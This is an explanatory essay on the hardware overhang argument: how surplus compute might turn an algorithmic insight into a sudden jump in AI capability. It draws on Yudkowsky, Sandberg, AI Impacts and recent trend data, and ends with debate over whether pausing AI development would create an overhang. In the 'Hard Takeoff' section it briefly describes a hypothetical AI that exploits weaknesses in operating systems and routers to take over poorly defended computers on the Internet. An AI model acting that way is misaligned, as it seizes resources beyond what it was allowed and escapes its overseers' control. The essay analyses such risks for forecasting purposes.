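# The hardware overhang argument: surplus computing power and sudden jumps in AI capability

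## What is a hardware overhang, and how could it turn one insight into a sudden jump?

According to the hardware overhang argument, computing power can outpace the knowledge of how to use it for artificial intelligence (AI). One key insight could then greatly increase AI capability almost at once, because the machines needed would already exist.

The argument dates from a time when nobody knew whether the hardware or the software for human-level AI would come first. People who worry about AI adopted it because a sudden jump would leave little time to react. They call the extreme case a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it too fast for people to respond. In later debates, especially over whether to pause AI development, "overhang" gained other meanings, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion.

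Compute is the computing power used for AI, meaning either the chips or the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) they perform. Training is the computation that produces a model, the finished AI program, and inference is the computation that runs it. A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use, but a single use costs far less than training. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones, 2020) cited an estimate of $5 million in compute for training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, and estimated that running it produced about 500 pages of text per dollar. At that rate, $5 million would have bought 2.5 billion pages.

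A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, guessed that the later GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training and about eight to run. If that guess is roughly right, the chips that trained GPT-4 could afterwards run about 1,250 copies of it. The reader added that tripling a model's size multiplies the computing power needed to train it by nine but the computing power needed to run it by only three, so the gap widens as models grow.

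Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. If a new method does a job in a tenth of the operations, it helps with that job as much as having ten times the chips would. The overhang argument depends on this equivalence between better methods and more hardware.

### Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, published the blog post "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December 2008. The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve itself very fast, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) ("foom" is slang for such a burst of self-improvement). "Hard Takeoff" gives several reasons to expect a sudden jump, including more than one form of surplus hardware.

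The simplest form is what Yudkowsky called a resource bonanza. An AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors might be improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years. It then finds weaknesses in the code of operating systems and routers, and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet. Its methods are no better than they were the day before, but it has much more computing power. Renting a bigger cloud would have the same effect.

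How much extra computing power helps depends on the AI's methods. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. Chess programs that search by brute force need exponentially more computing for steady gains in strength, whereas human players seem to improve roughly in line with their hours of study. For an AI somewhere between the two, he guessed that 10,000 times the compute might give only a 10-fold speedup in its rate of improvement, which would turn the fifty-year plan into a five-year plan. If the relationship is a power law, speed grows with the fourth root of compute.

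Five years is not a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky's argument for one also relies on feedback. Every later improvement to the code runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it helps more and is more likely to lead to the next improvement. He compared this to piling up uranium, where each atom behaves as before but a large enough pile starts a chain reaction. He also contrasted the growth of hominid brains, about fivefold over some five million years, with a successful AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. None of these figures is a measurement, and he said he did not believe mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff.

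Yudkowsky described a "subtler" hardware overhang that is closer to the argument as people now know it. Processors in 2008 ran at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second at best, a ratio of 20 million. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time takes fewer than 100 steps in sequence, and Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's vast parallelism mostly makes up for this slowness. If so, a midsize cluster with the right program might think faster than a person, even with less total computing power. Nobody knew how to write that program, so getting it right could bring a "huge, discontinuous jolt". The ratio is weak evidence about relative speeds of thought, though, because a processor cycle and a round of neural firing are different amounts of work, and billions of neurons can work at the same time.

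The post also briefly mentions a data overhang, meaning that people have gathered experimental results but use them badly. A better reasoner could presumably make discoveries from those results without waiting for new experiments.

Yudkowsky treated this as separate from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own methods. He illustrated recursive self-improvement with a bond. A constant investment grows steadily, *y = mt*, but reinvesting the returns gives *dy/dt = my*, which produces exponential growth, *y = e^(mt)*. When AI systems improve AI research and the research produces better AI systems, the loop is known as an intelligence explosion, and it can in principle run without any idle chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a version that depends only on better software for existing hardware. Conversely,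 an AI that never improves itself can still go from one copy to thousands if enough hardware is available.

His list also included "insight," by which he meant the AI coming to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. In the overhang argument, the insight can come earlier and from anyone, including a human researcher working without AI help.

### The argument in five premises

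Yudkowsky did not set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Hardware is plentiful: far more compute exists than a well-designed human-level system would need. Otherwise the first such system takes up most of what there is, and further copies have to wait for new chips.
2. Software is the bottleneck. If adding chips could make up for poor methods, developers would buy the capability step by step and use up the surplus on the way.
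3. The missing piece is small and arrives at once. Suppose researchers need hundreds of pieces instead: AI then improves as each one comes in, and no single day stands out.
4. Whoever has the insight can quickly divert existing hardware to it. Reluctant owners, unsuitable chips or years of rewriting software would stretch the jump over the length of the delay.
5. More compute then yields much more capability. If returns fall off steeply, ten thousand copies may achieve little more than ten, and the surplus hardly matters.

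Hanson disputed the idea that a small missing piece could do so much. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had key insights years before almost anyone else and a skilled team to pursue them, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that human brains differed from Engelbart's project in how strongly their gains fed back into further gains. That may be right, but it supports the case for an intelligence explosion without showing that the missing piece of AI is small.

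A different objection concerns whether hardware would sit idle in the first place. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014) is a discussion from an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also uses the term "hardware overhang". One participant found it surprising that a project close to human-level AI would not already be using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap, helpful and able to replace good software to some extent. Another suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that nothing works at all until it suddenly does, but added that something other than the overhang would then have to explain the jump.

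I think this is the most damaging point anyone has made against the argument in its simple form.

 Surplus hardware can magnify a leap in methods, but the leap itself has to come from somewhere else.

Diverting hardware can also take longer than the argument allows, because programmers may need years to learn how to use it well. A participant in the same group quoted Mark Cerny, lead architect of the PlayStation 4, as saying that developers had by then spent eight years learning the PlayStation 3's processor in depth. The extra compute may also yield less than expected. Yudkowsky himself doubted that more minds can replace better ones. He wrote that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and he expected far more from enlarging a single mind than from adding minds that talk to each other. So a surplus that only allows more copies of an AI may be worth much less than its size suggests.

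### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the world's stock of suitable chips performs 10^21 operations a second, and the best known method needs all of it to run one human-level system. Then someone finds a method that needs only 10^17. The number of systems that can run at once is the stock divided by the need:

10^21 / 10^17 = 10^4 = 10,000 copies.

No factory has made a new chip. Now suppose that efficiency improves sixfold every year instead. Solving 6^*t* = 10,000 gives *t* = ln 10,000 / ln 6, so reaching the same point would take about 5.1 years. There would be six copies after one year, 36 after two, 216 after three and almost 1,300 after four. The end point is the same, but governments and companies would have had about five years to see it coming.

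The argument therefore depends on how large single insights are. At a background rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold insight delivers about 1.3 years of progress at once, and a hundredfold insight about 2.6 years. Only an insight worth roughly 10,000-fold would deliver the whole five years of progress in one step.

The same arithmetic limits the surplus. Before the insight, one human-level system must need more than the whole stock of computing power, or somebody could already have run it. If the insight cuts that requirement by a factor of *k*, the stock at that moment can run fewer than *k* copies, for example, fewer than ten copies if the insight is tenfold.

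Two things can lift the ceiling. First, no project controls all the world's hardware. If the leading project has a thousandth of it, the first system appears only once it needs no more than that thousandth, and the world's other chips could then run about a thousand more copies. A tenfold insight on top of that could raise the number to nearly 10,000. The diversion of hardware matters most here, because the extra machines belong to other people. Second, the old methods might never reach human level, however much computing power they had, like Cyc on its Moon-sized computer. The insight then has no finite size, so the ceiling disappears.

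### Late software and early software

In October 2010, Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (Yudkowsky's organisation), and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, turned the idea into a claim about timing in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The paper starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that hardware as powerful as the brain will become cheap within a few decades and the software will follow within about two decades more, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to working software. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what follows if the critics are right.

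Sandberg (2010) argued in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*, that the sharpness of an AI takeoff depends on how hard the software is to develop. If it is easy, human-level AI arrives early, on hardware close to the limit of what its makers can afford. Few spare machines are left to run more copies, so growth at first keeps pace with the supply of new chips, and the takeoff is gentler. If the software is hard, hardware keeps improving long after it has passed the level that a human-level system needs. This surplus is the "hardware overhang". When the software finally arrives, its owners can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones, which makes the takeoff sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

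Suppose hardware capacity doubles every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after hardware could first run one copy of it. After those ten doublings, the hardware can run 1,024 copies.

Sandberg took the late case seriously because software seemed to depend on rare ideas. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that 10,000 people working for one year could not match 1,000 people working for ten, because experiments have to be done one after another.

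But a late arrival does not by itself produce a surplus. If methods improve in modest steps, the compute needed for a human-level system falls until the leading project can afford it. The first system appears at that point, whether in 2030 or 2070, and is expensive in either case. A late arrival brings a sudden jump only if the last step is large, or if the leading project had been using a small share of the available chips. Takeoff can therefore be both late and smooth if progress comes from many small insights that take a long time to find.

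### What people mean by "overhang"

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software for them. If the owners of that hardware use it for AI, there will probably be a great many powerful systems as soon as there is one. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be very expensive and will stay rare.

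Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that this rarity might not last in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. An AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power might, they said, discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter and faster ones. They also noted that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, the hardware used for training can run many copies once training ends. The 1,250 copies of GPT-4 are an example. Freeing up hardware this way requires no surprise discovery, only that training take much more computing power than inference.

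By 2023 researchers were using the term in so many ways that Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised them to avoid it or define it every time. He had asked friends what it meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he thought was not a useful concept. A reply to the post explained that this is because very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods. In the worked example, a stock of 10^21 operations a second supports one system or 10,000 depending on the method, so the claim that enough hardware exists is uninformative unless it specifies how good the algorithms are. The reply added that forecasts should consider how much hardware a lab uses and could use, since no lab can use the whole global supply.

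Another commenter defended a narrower version of the idea, arguing that we may be one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI with far less compute than the largest training runs use, and that this possibility is worth discussing even if nobody can measure it. This is a reasonable revision, but it shifts the uncertainty from chips, which people can count, to undiscovered ideas.

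Stein-Perlman suggested "training overhang" as the standard definition, meaning that the largest training runs could quickly be made much larger with hardware and money already available. Jones had described such a situation in 2020. He compared the $5 million of compute used for GPT-3 with the roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and capital investment, and he thought projects a hundred times larger could follow within months. This would require executives to change their minds about what language models were worth, but it wouldn't require a new algorithm. Jones estimated that the chips for one GPT-3 came to about 1% of a quarter's data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main supplier, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at the same time could still exhaust the supply.

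A pause can create a different kind of overhang. While AI development is restricted and chips keep improving or accumulating, unused room for larger training runs or faster research builds up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), also by Stein-Perlman, uses the word in this sense and examines how quickly leading labs could increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. Labs can use this surplus once the restriction is lifted or they evade it, whereas using the surplus in "Hard Takeoff" requires a discovery.

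## Do the trends show surplus compute waiting for an insight?

Nobody can directly observe a hardware overhang as AI Impacts defined it, because the size of the surplus depends on software that doesn't exist yet. People can instead measure how much performance newer software gets out of old machines, how fast AI methods improve, whether the improvements come in large steps, and whether capability has ever jumped.

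### Old computers with new chess programs

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 linked computers and 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much less hardware a better program would have needed.

The experiment used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It played 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs, with a limit on how many positions it could search per game. Old benchmark results linked each limit to a processor speed and a year. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. An ordinary 486 desktop PC from 1994, three years before the match, could manage 70 million, enough to run Stockfish at the champion's level. At its widest, the gap between new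 and old programs was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times the compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

An error of up to 50% in the speed estimates hardly matters for a gap that large. A bigger problem is that the test kept memory constant, which may make the 1994 machine look better than it was.

The chess result supports the premise that existing hardware can do far more with better software, but not the idea that the missing software is small. By one rough estimate, Stockfish gained about 700 rating points in eight years at constant compute, so the improvement came over many versions. To get the same result, a programmer in 1994 would have needed all of that accumulated work at once.

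Chess may also be an unusually favourable case. A conventional chess program can run on a slow machine by searching fewer positions, but a neural network has to fit in memory to run at all. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and larger networks may not run on such machines. If human-level AI needs chips with a lot of fast memory, as today's language models do, older chips add little to the surplus. The gap in chess also narrowed on the slowest computers, where no program could do much.

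### How fast methods improve

The usual estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance historically fell about threefold a year. This estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), they analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and put the total gain at about 22,000-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

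A newer estimate doubles the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C = k* ln *F + b*,

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. Models from the same family share their methods and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives *k*, which came out at 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing one by the other gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about a sixfold fall in the compute needed each year.

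That is the sixfold rate in the earlier worked example, and it is very uncertain. The value of *k* is based on only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama families, and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation. For each capability level that some model had reached between 2023 and 2025, the analysis tracked how the minimum training compute needed to reach that level fell over time. The estimated fall was 60-fold a year by a weighted average across levels, and 16-fold by the median.

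One critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If one developer reaches a capability level by using enormous compute on mediocre methods, the next developer to reach it will seem to have made a large gain in efficiency. A rerun without those models still gave a 44-fold gain by the weighted average and 16-fold by the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. The estimates still vary worryingly across capability levels, from a twofold yearly gain at one level to almost 30,000-fold at another. MIRI's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold gain, with an 80% chance of between twofold and 200-fold.

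Catching up is easier than discovery, so the 60-fold figure, even if it is right, doesn't mean that the frontier moves ten times faster than Ho and colleagues thought. A later developer knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train a small model on a larger model's output. The first developer to reach a capability has none of this help. In the overhang argument, the catch-up rate therefore applies to what happens after the first powerful system appears. At 16-fold a year, hardware that could train one such system today could train 16 a year later.

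In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the best evidence from inside a company, the firm's pretraining record, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute is now a poor guide to a model's capabilities. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models.

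### One large step or many small ones

A yearly average doesn't show whether progress came in many small steps or a few large ones, and only a large step would produce the jump that "Hard Takeoff" describes.

The best candidate for a large step is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that leading language models still use. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper put its advantage over earlier designs at about 60-fold, which equals nearly four years of progress at the threefold yearly rate of that period.

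Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the older LSTM (long short-term memory network), but the combined advantage was only 7.9-fold.

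The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the old method grows with the compute used. Extending this trend to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold. At 2023 budgets, switching to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the 2022 correction account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

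These are long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. The result is also sensitive to the exact slope for LSTMs, and it is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier total. Better data and many small improvements might explain that gap.

Still, if the picture is even roughly right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from growth in compute. If developers had adopted the transformer and then discovered nothing else, their methods would still have seemed to improve every year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with a standard transformer. Davidson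 (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their methods with ones only a few months old, in which case this illusion would have little effect on their internal figures.

Scale-dependence can both weaken and strengthen the overhang argument. A method like the transformer looks modest in a small experiment, so a lone researcher may not recognise it, and its full value arrives only as budgets grow, which took years for the transformer. But budgets grow slowly only if money or chips are short. If a developer could move straight from a small test to a run a thousand times larger, the gains that the transformer delivered gradually could arrive together. So an insight of this kind is most dangerous when there is also a training overhang.

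Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI and says he has no experience training language models, thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, have together brought perhaps a tenfold gain. As a check, he used nanochat, a small open program that can train a model to match OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and eightfold from better data, though these factors are guesses chosen to fit the total.

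Byrnes thinks slow progress in methods is evidence for a sudden takeoff. If researchers get close to the best possible version of an approach soon after they find it, a new approach would also mature quickly. If language models had needed thousands of person-years of small improvements to become efficient, a successor would probably need the same, and everyone would have time to watch it develop.

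*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes up the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. In Byrnes's version, the system would be a successor to language models that works more like the brain. It would not get its abilities from a huge stock of human text, and it could learn from scratch on modest hardware, so its developers could run many experiments quickly. The chips that companies bought for language models would then be an enormous surplus.

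Trends in language models can't refute this, because the new method would not follow them. The human brain is some evidence that such a method exists, since people learn from far less text than a language model does, but it is weak evidence that anyone will find the method all at once or that it will run well on chips designed for something else. A new approach would also have to overtake language models that improve every year, so the later it arrives, the smaller the jump from the best existing AI. Byrnes himself doesn't regard the history of language models as strong evidence either way.

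### Idle chips and chips that could change jobs

A chip can be surplus because it is idle or because its owner could switch it to a more valuable use. The overhang argument requires only the second kind of surplus. A data centre used for advertising or video could quickly switch to running a powerful new AI if somebody paid enough.

Reports of a chip shortage or glut are weaker evidence about a hardware overhang than they seem. A glut would leave machines idle, but even in a shortage, when most machines are in use, a company with a far better new method could outbid other customers because it would earn more from each chip.

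The share of AI compute that leading developers already hold matters more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has found that frontier labs use under half of it. If the labs together had 40%, taking over every other AI chip in the world would multiply their supply by only 2.5. A single lab with a tenth of the stock could increase its supply tenfold at most. In the earlier worked example, a project with a thousandth of the world's chips could increase its supply a thousandfold by diverting the rest. Such a large increase was plausible when AI used a small share of the world's computers. It is now much less plausible for the companies most likely to have the insight, although it is still possible for an unknown team like the one in *Foom & Doom 1*.

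Kaplan's figures suggest a different kind of surplus. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days. A company with several hundred thousand chips could train a much larger model, which is a training overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense.

But the other chips are already in use, serving customers' requests and running experiments, and Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute for experiments speeds progress up by 2^0.45, or 37%. A lab that moved its experiment chips to one giant training run would give up that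 research. The exponents are assumptions, but they help explain why a lab would use extra chips for research instead of leaving them idle.

OpenAI may have provided the clearest recent example of a training overhang being used up. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

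In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use the spare compute in several successively larger runs, all within five or six months. gw presents this as the default explanation that others should have to beat, not as an established fact. If this is right, something close to the overhang mechanism has already happened, because removing a technical obstacle suddenly made existing hardware more useful. Yet putting the spare compute to use took months and several models. According to Radar Digital, improvement on measures of what the models could do did not speed up nearly as much as improvement in the loss.

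### Has capability jumped?

The best long record of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to put many tests on one scale. In the method's original units, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The rate nearly doubled, from 0.35 a year before April 2024 to 0.69 a year afterwards.

The statistical test for such breaks is not very reliable. In simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. The 2024 break is more believable because growth on a different measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, also sped up that year, by 40% according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

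The likely cause is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. This is a fair test of the overhang argument, because the new method could build on existing models and chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the method is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Kaplan's data show the same effect within Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal capability index. An important insight arrived while plenty of hardware was available, and the trend became steeper without a visible leap. Part of the reason may be that reasoning models need much more inference compute for each answer, so the insight increased the demand for hardware as well as making better use of it.

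The speedup also didn't reach every company at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, separates the index by developer and finds that the pace roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has a different explanation. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considers most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in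 October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half because research compute also grew. If METR is right, the acceleration comes from the start of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, rather than from surplus chips.

A jump that supports the strong form of the argument should put one model at least two years ahead of the overall trend, without a matching increase in its training compute. This threshold comes from Ho and colleagues' formula, in which an insight that makes compute *m* times as effective raises capability by *k* ln *m*. A tenfold insight adds 0.39 units, or about eight months of the overall trend. The 10,000-fold insight in the worked example adds 1.55 units at once, or 2.8 years of the trend, with a range of about two to three and a half years given the uncertainty in *k*. The earlier figure of five years counted progress from algorithms alone,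 while the overall trend also includes growing compute.

The choice of scale changes how dramatic this looks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. Ho and colleagues' own conversion equates a gain of 1.55 units with about a 300-fold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete, from one hour to almost eight working weeks. "Years ahead of trend" avoids some of this difficulty because it compares when a model reached a score with when other models would have been expected to reach it.

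By that standard, the most striking release of 2026 made only a small jump. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. If the two indexes behave alike, that lead corresponds to a three- to sevenfold gain in effective compute. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, was only about one point above the old line.

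## Would a pause in AI development create an overhang?

Since 2023, people debating whether to pause AI development have worried that a pause would itself create an overhang. Surplus compute would go unused because a rule limits its use, rather than because developers don't know how to use it. The fear is that AI capabilities would jump when the rule ends.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made an early version of the case, though to defend moving quickly rather than to oppose a pause. He divided possible futures by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, comes soon or late, and whether the takeoff is slow or fast. He thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was safest, partly because an early arrival would probably leave "less of a compute overhang". This resembles Sandberg's point that takeoff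 is gentler when the software comes early. But an early arrival could leave more of a training overhang, because companies would reach AGI while spending far less on a training run than they could.

In an online debate later in 2023, AI researcher Nora Belrose used the argument against a pause. Most proposals at the time would have stopped work on AI software but left hardware research alone, since graphics chips have so many other uses that restricting them is politically much harder. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper inference lets a model try many answers and check its own work. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, Belrose expected a rapid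 and fairly discontinuous rise in capability. Lifting it gradually would only partly help, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

A commenter on LessWrong reached a far larger figure for a pause of only three years. The commenter assumed three new generations of chips, each four times better, for a 64-fold gain. An equal gain from algorithms brought the total to 4,096-fold, and training budgets that double every year brought it to about 32,000-fold. Belrose's rate of hardware improvement gives 2.3-fold over the same three years. Faster chip improvement accounts for a factor of 28 in the gap between the two estimates, and the rest comes from assuming that research continues and budgets keep growing while governments ban the largest training runs.

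### What happens when the pause ends

Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, describes two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. In the other, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

Take a hypothetical two-year pause on larger training runs, and suppose the compute available for the largest run grows fourfold a year throughout. If the largest run at the start uses one unit of compute, the largest runs afterwards are:

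| Years since the pause began | No pause | Old rate resumes | Full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (pause ends) | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 256 |

If the old rate resumes, there is no leap. With full catch-up, the largest run grows 4^2 = 16-fold at once.

Even with full catch-up, a pause delays some systems and brings none forward. A system that takes 4 units to train appears in year 2 instead of year 1. A system that takes 64 units appears in year 3, as it would have without a pause, or in year 5 if growth resumes at the old rate with no catch-up. Anyone who objects to a pause with full catch-up because of overhang has to believe that the added danger of going from 1 unit to 16 overnight, rather than over two years, outweighs the benefit of the delay.

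The size of the leap in capability depends on whether the pause also stops research on better methods. By Ho and colleagues' formula, 16 times the compute with unchanged methods equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. If researchers keep improving their methods sixfold a year, and developers apply two years of those gains at once along with the extra compute, effective compute rises 576-fold, which equals almost the full two years of progress. A cap on training runs alone therefore leaves a larger overhang than a pause on all AI research.

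A pause might bring later systems forward by leading researchers who can't get more compute to look harder for efficient methods, some of which may also work at larger scale. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because it implies that labs had been making much less algorithmic progress than they could. In addition, some improvements help only in large training runs, as the transformer's history suggests, and a cap would delay those.

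He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models but didn't know where. Full catch-up is unlikely because labs learn by doing. A training run of 10^28 operations goes better for a lab that completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and AI tools speed up research. A pause interrupts all of these.

An overhang also does no harm as long as the cap is stable and nobody can evade it, because developers can't use the spare chips. The danger comes from a cap that ends abruptly, perhaps because it expires, a court strikes it down or a government lifts it out of fear of a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman advised governments to plan from the start for how the cap will end, by raising it gradually or by moving to safety audits of training runs.

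Supporters of a pause made a similar point against Belrose. They wanted the pause as a stop-gap until there were lasting international rules, and said that nobody was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove every limit. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not make those rules any more likely.

### Is fast progress worse than early progress?

The argument for this is that time becomes more valuable as AI approaches dangerous levels. Safety researchers can probably learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous model than from a month with a weak one, and governments and auditors can practise on the stronger model. A sudden jump in capability takes those months away. Belrose pointed to past research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Before GPT-3, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment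 on, and Belrose thought their theoretical work had achieved very little.

A LessWrong post drafted in August 2023 replies that this argument assumes a side effect of pausing outweighs the main effect, which is the time gained. That is possible, but the argument's proponents have to show it. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive within five years, a five-year pause postpones it, whatever happens afterwards.

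The post also argues that the side effect is smaller than people suppose. With less demand from AI labs, companies would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would also need time to use up the surplus, because many of the steps must be done in sequence. For someone who expects the last stretch before powerful AI to take only a couple of years anyway, an overhang is a concern only if developers can use it up within months.

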